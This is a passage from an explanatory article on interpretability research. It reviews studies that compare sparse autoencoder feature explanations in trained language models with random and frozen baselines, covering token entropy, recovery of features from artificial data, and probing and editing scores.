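The output is a sum of new directions $WD$ with the same sparse coefficients $z$, so an SAE can still look for those directions. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found similar behaviour in small random networks with a ReLU. When they passed word vectors through such a network, SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than they needed for the original vectors. Random layers may therefore both preserve the structure of their input and make it sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

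Dictionary size might partly explain why small random models scored worse. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the largest model have 262,144 features, enough for several per token, but those for the smallest have only 32,768. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier to classify. However, they got similar scores for the 1-billion-parameter model using an SAE with only twice as many features as activations, so size can't be the whole explanation.

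A high average score isn't evidence that the explanations reveal the model's learned computation, because a random model with no learned computation can get the same average. This doesn't make any individual explanation false, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

### Token entropy as a measure of abstractness

To find what the scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Let $p_v$ be the share of the feature's total activation, across its exemplars, that falls on token $v$. The entropy is

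$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A feature that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of $\log 4$, or 2 bits. The published values seem to use a different scale, but 0 still means that a feature fires on only one token.

In the trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to meaning rather than to particular words. In the random models it stays low. A feature in layer 20 of the trained model fires on surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Features with both high entropy and a high score appeared in the trained model, whereas in the random models, features that fired on a wider spread of tokens generally had lower scores.

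Entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness. The control's features have high entropy because they fire on unrelated words, and a feature with low entropy isn't necessarily simple. For example, a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" has an entropy of 0, but the network needs context to compute it. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

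Individual features also show how little the score depends on whether an explanation captures context. One feature in layer 16 of the trained model fires on house numbers in Austrian, Swiss and Italian addresses. Its explanation mentions only numbers used as identifiers or reference values in formal and technical texts, omitting the address context that makes the feature more than a number detector. It still scores 0.957, almost as high as the 0.969 for an explanation about the word "record" in the same layer of the model with random weights and trained embeddings.

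Some explanations of random features score well even though they are probably wrong. For example, the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" scores 0.946 for one feature in the all-random model. The five texts displayed for that feature contain no thanks, but all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The feature may fire on words of thanks elsewhere, but the explanation misses what these five texts share. As with the rules that pass fuzzing tests without an explanation, a high score here doesn't guarantee that the scorer relied on a correct description.

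### Recovering known features from artificial data

Instead of randomising the language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAE. They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the correct answer. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, built from a set of 3,200 random directions $f_i$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

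Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest direction in the SAE's decoder.

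They tested four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

| Frequencies of the true features | SAE type | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none |
| all equal | TopK | not stated | 99.9% |
| a few common, most rare | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |
| a few common, most rare | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |

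The 7–9% is less surprising given that, in the unequal setting, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations. An SAE can explain much of the variance by finding only those features. That can't account for the equal setting, where BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. The features could be recovered, since TopK solved the same task. BatchTopK had instead found other directions that rebuilt the data fairly well.

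An explainer would still label those other directions, and some of the labels might fit, even though those directions didn't produce the data. But the artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, so the recovery rates don't carry over to language models.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three deliberately restricted ones:

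- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can change only the threshold at which a feature fires and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o mini explained 200 random features, using up to 15 strongly activating examples for each. It then scored each explanation by detection on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not activate it.

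The probing test finds the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures that feature's accuracy. The editing test replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

In the paper's abstract, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline, as the detailed results for BatchTopK show.

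| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that matches on editing. The frozen decoder is the best baseline on probing but does much worse on editing. The interpretability score is 0.88 in the main text and 0.87 in the abstract.

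"Random" also overstates how restricted the soft-frozen decoder is. A direction $d$ at the limit of its allowed range can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $r$ is the random start and training can choose any $v$ at right angles to it. The feature can therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept's direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen decoder has practically no chance of containing an arbitrary concept's exact direction, but a partial match is easy to reach. In their favour, tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. They also found that decoder directions in an ordinary SAE had moved little by the time it had achieved most of its reconstruction.

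For explanations of what activates a feature, the encoder matters more than the decoder. Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so training could still determine which texts activate each feature. The 0.88 shows that a high interpretability score doesn't require freely learned decoder directions, but not that features with random activation patterns are as easy to explain. The frozen encoder tests such patterns, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Still, 30% is a substantial share for untrained directions. Like the random directions in BERT, these features are computed from the activations of a trained language model, which already places similar texts close together.

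The probing and editing scores need their own baselines. Among tens of thousands of features, one will probably correlate with a concept by chance. The editing score averages two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving others alone, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Similar editing scores for trained and frozen SAEs on that model are therefore weak evidence, because neither kind does much better than no edit.

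Korznikov and colleagues also repeated their training runs with three random seeds. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for most of the comparisons, though many of the gaps are small. The interpretability scores come from a single run. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

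### Choosing the baseline

The two studies test different claims because they randomise different things. Using a random language model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned, while using a frozen SAE tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as any new SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure.

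Papers still use average scores as evidence of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that explanations of 100 neurons in a network with sparse activations scored 0.866 on average, against 0.667 for a dense network of the same width. This is good evidence that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. But each neuron in an untrained sparse network might also fire on a few particular tokens, so its explanation could score well too. Measuring how much of the 0.866 depends on training would require scoring the same sparse network with random weights.
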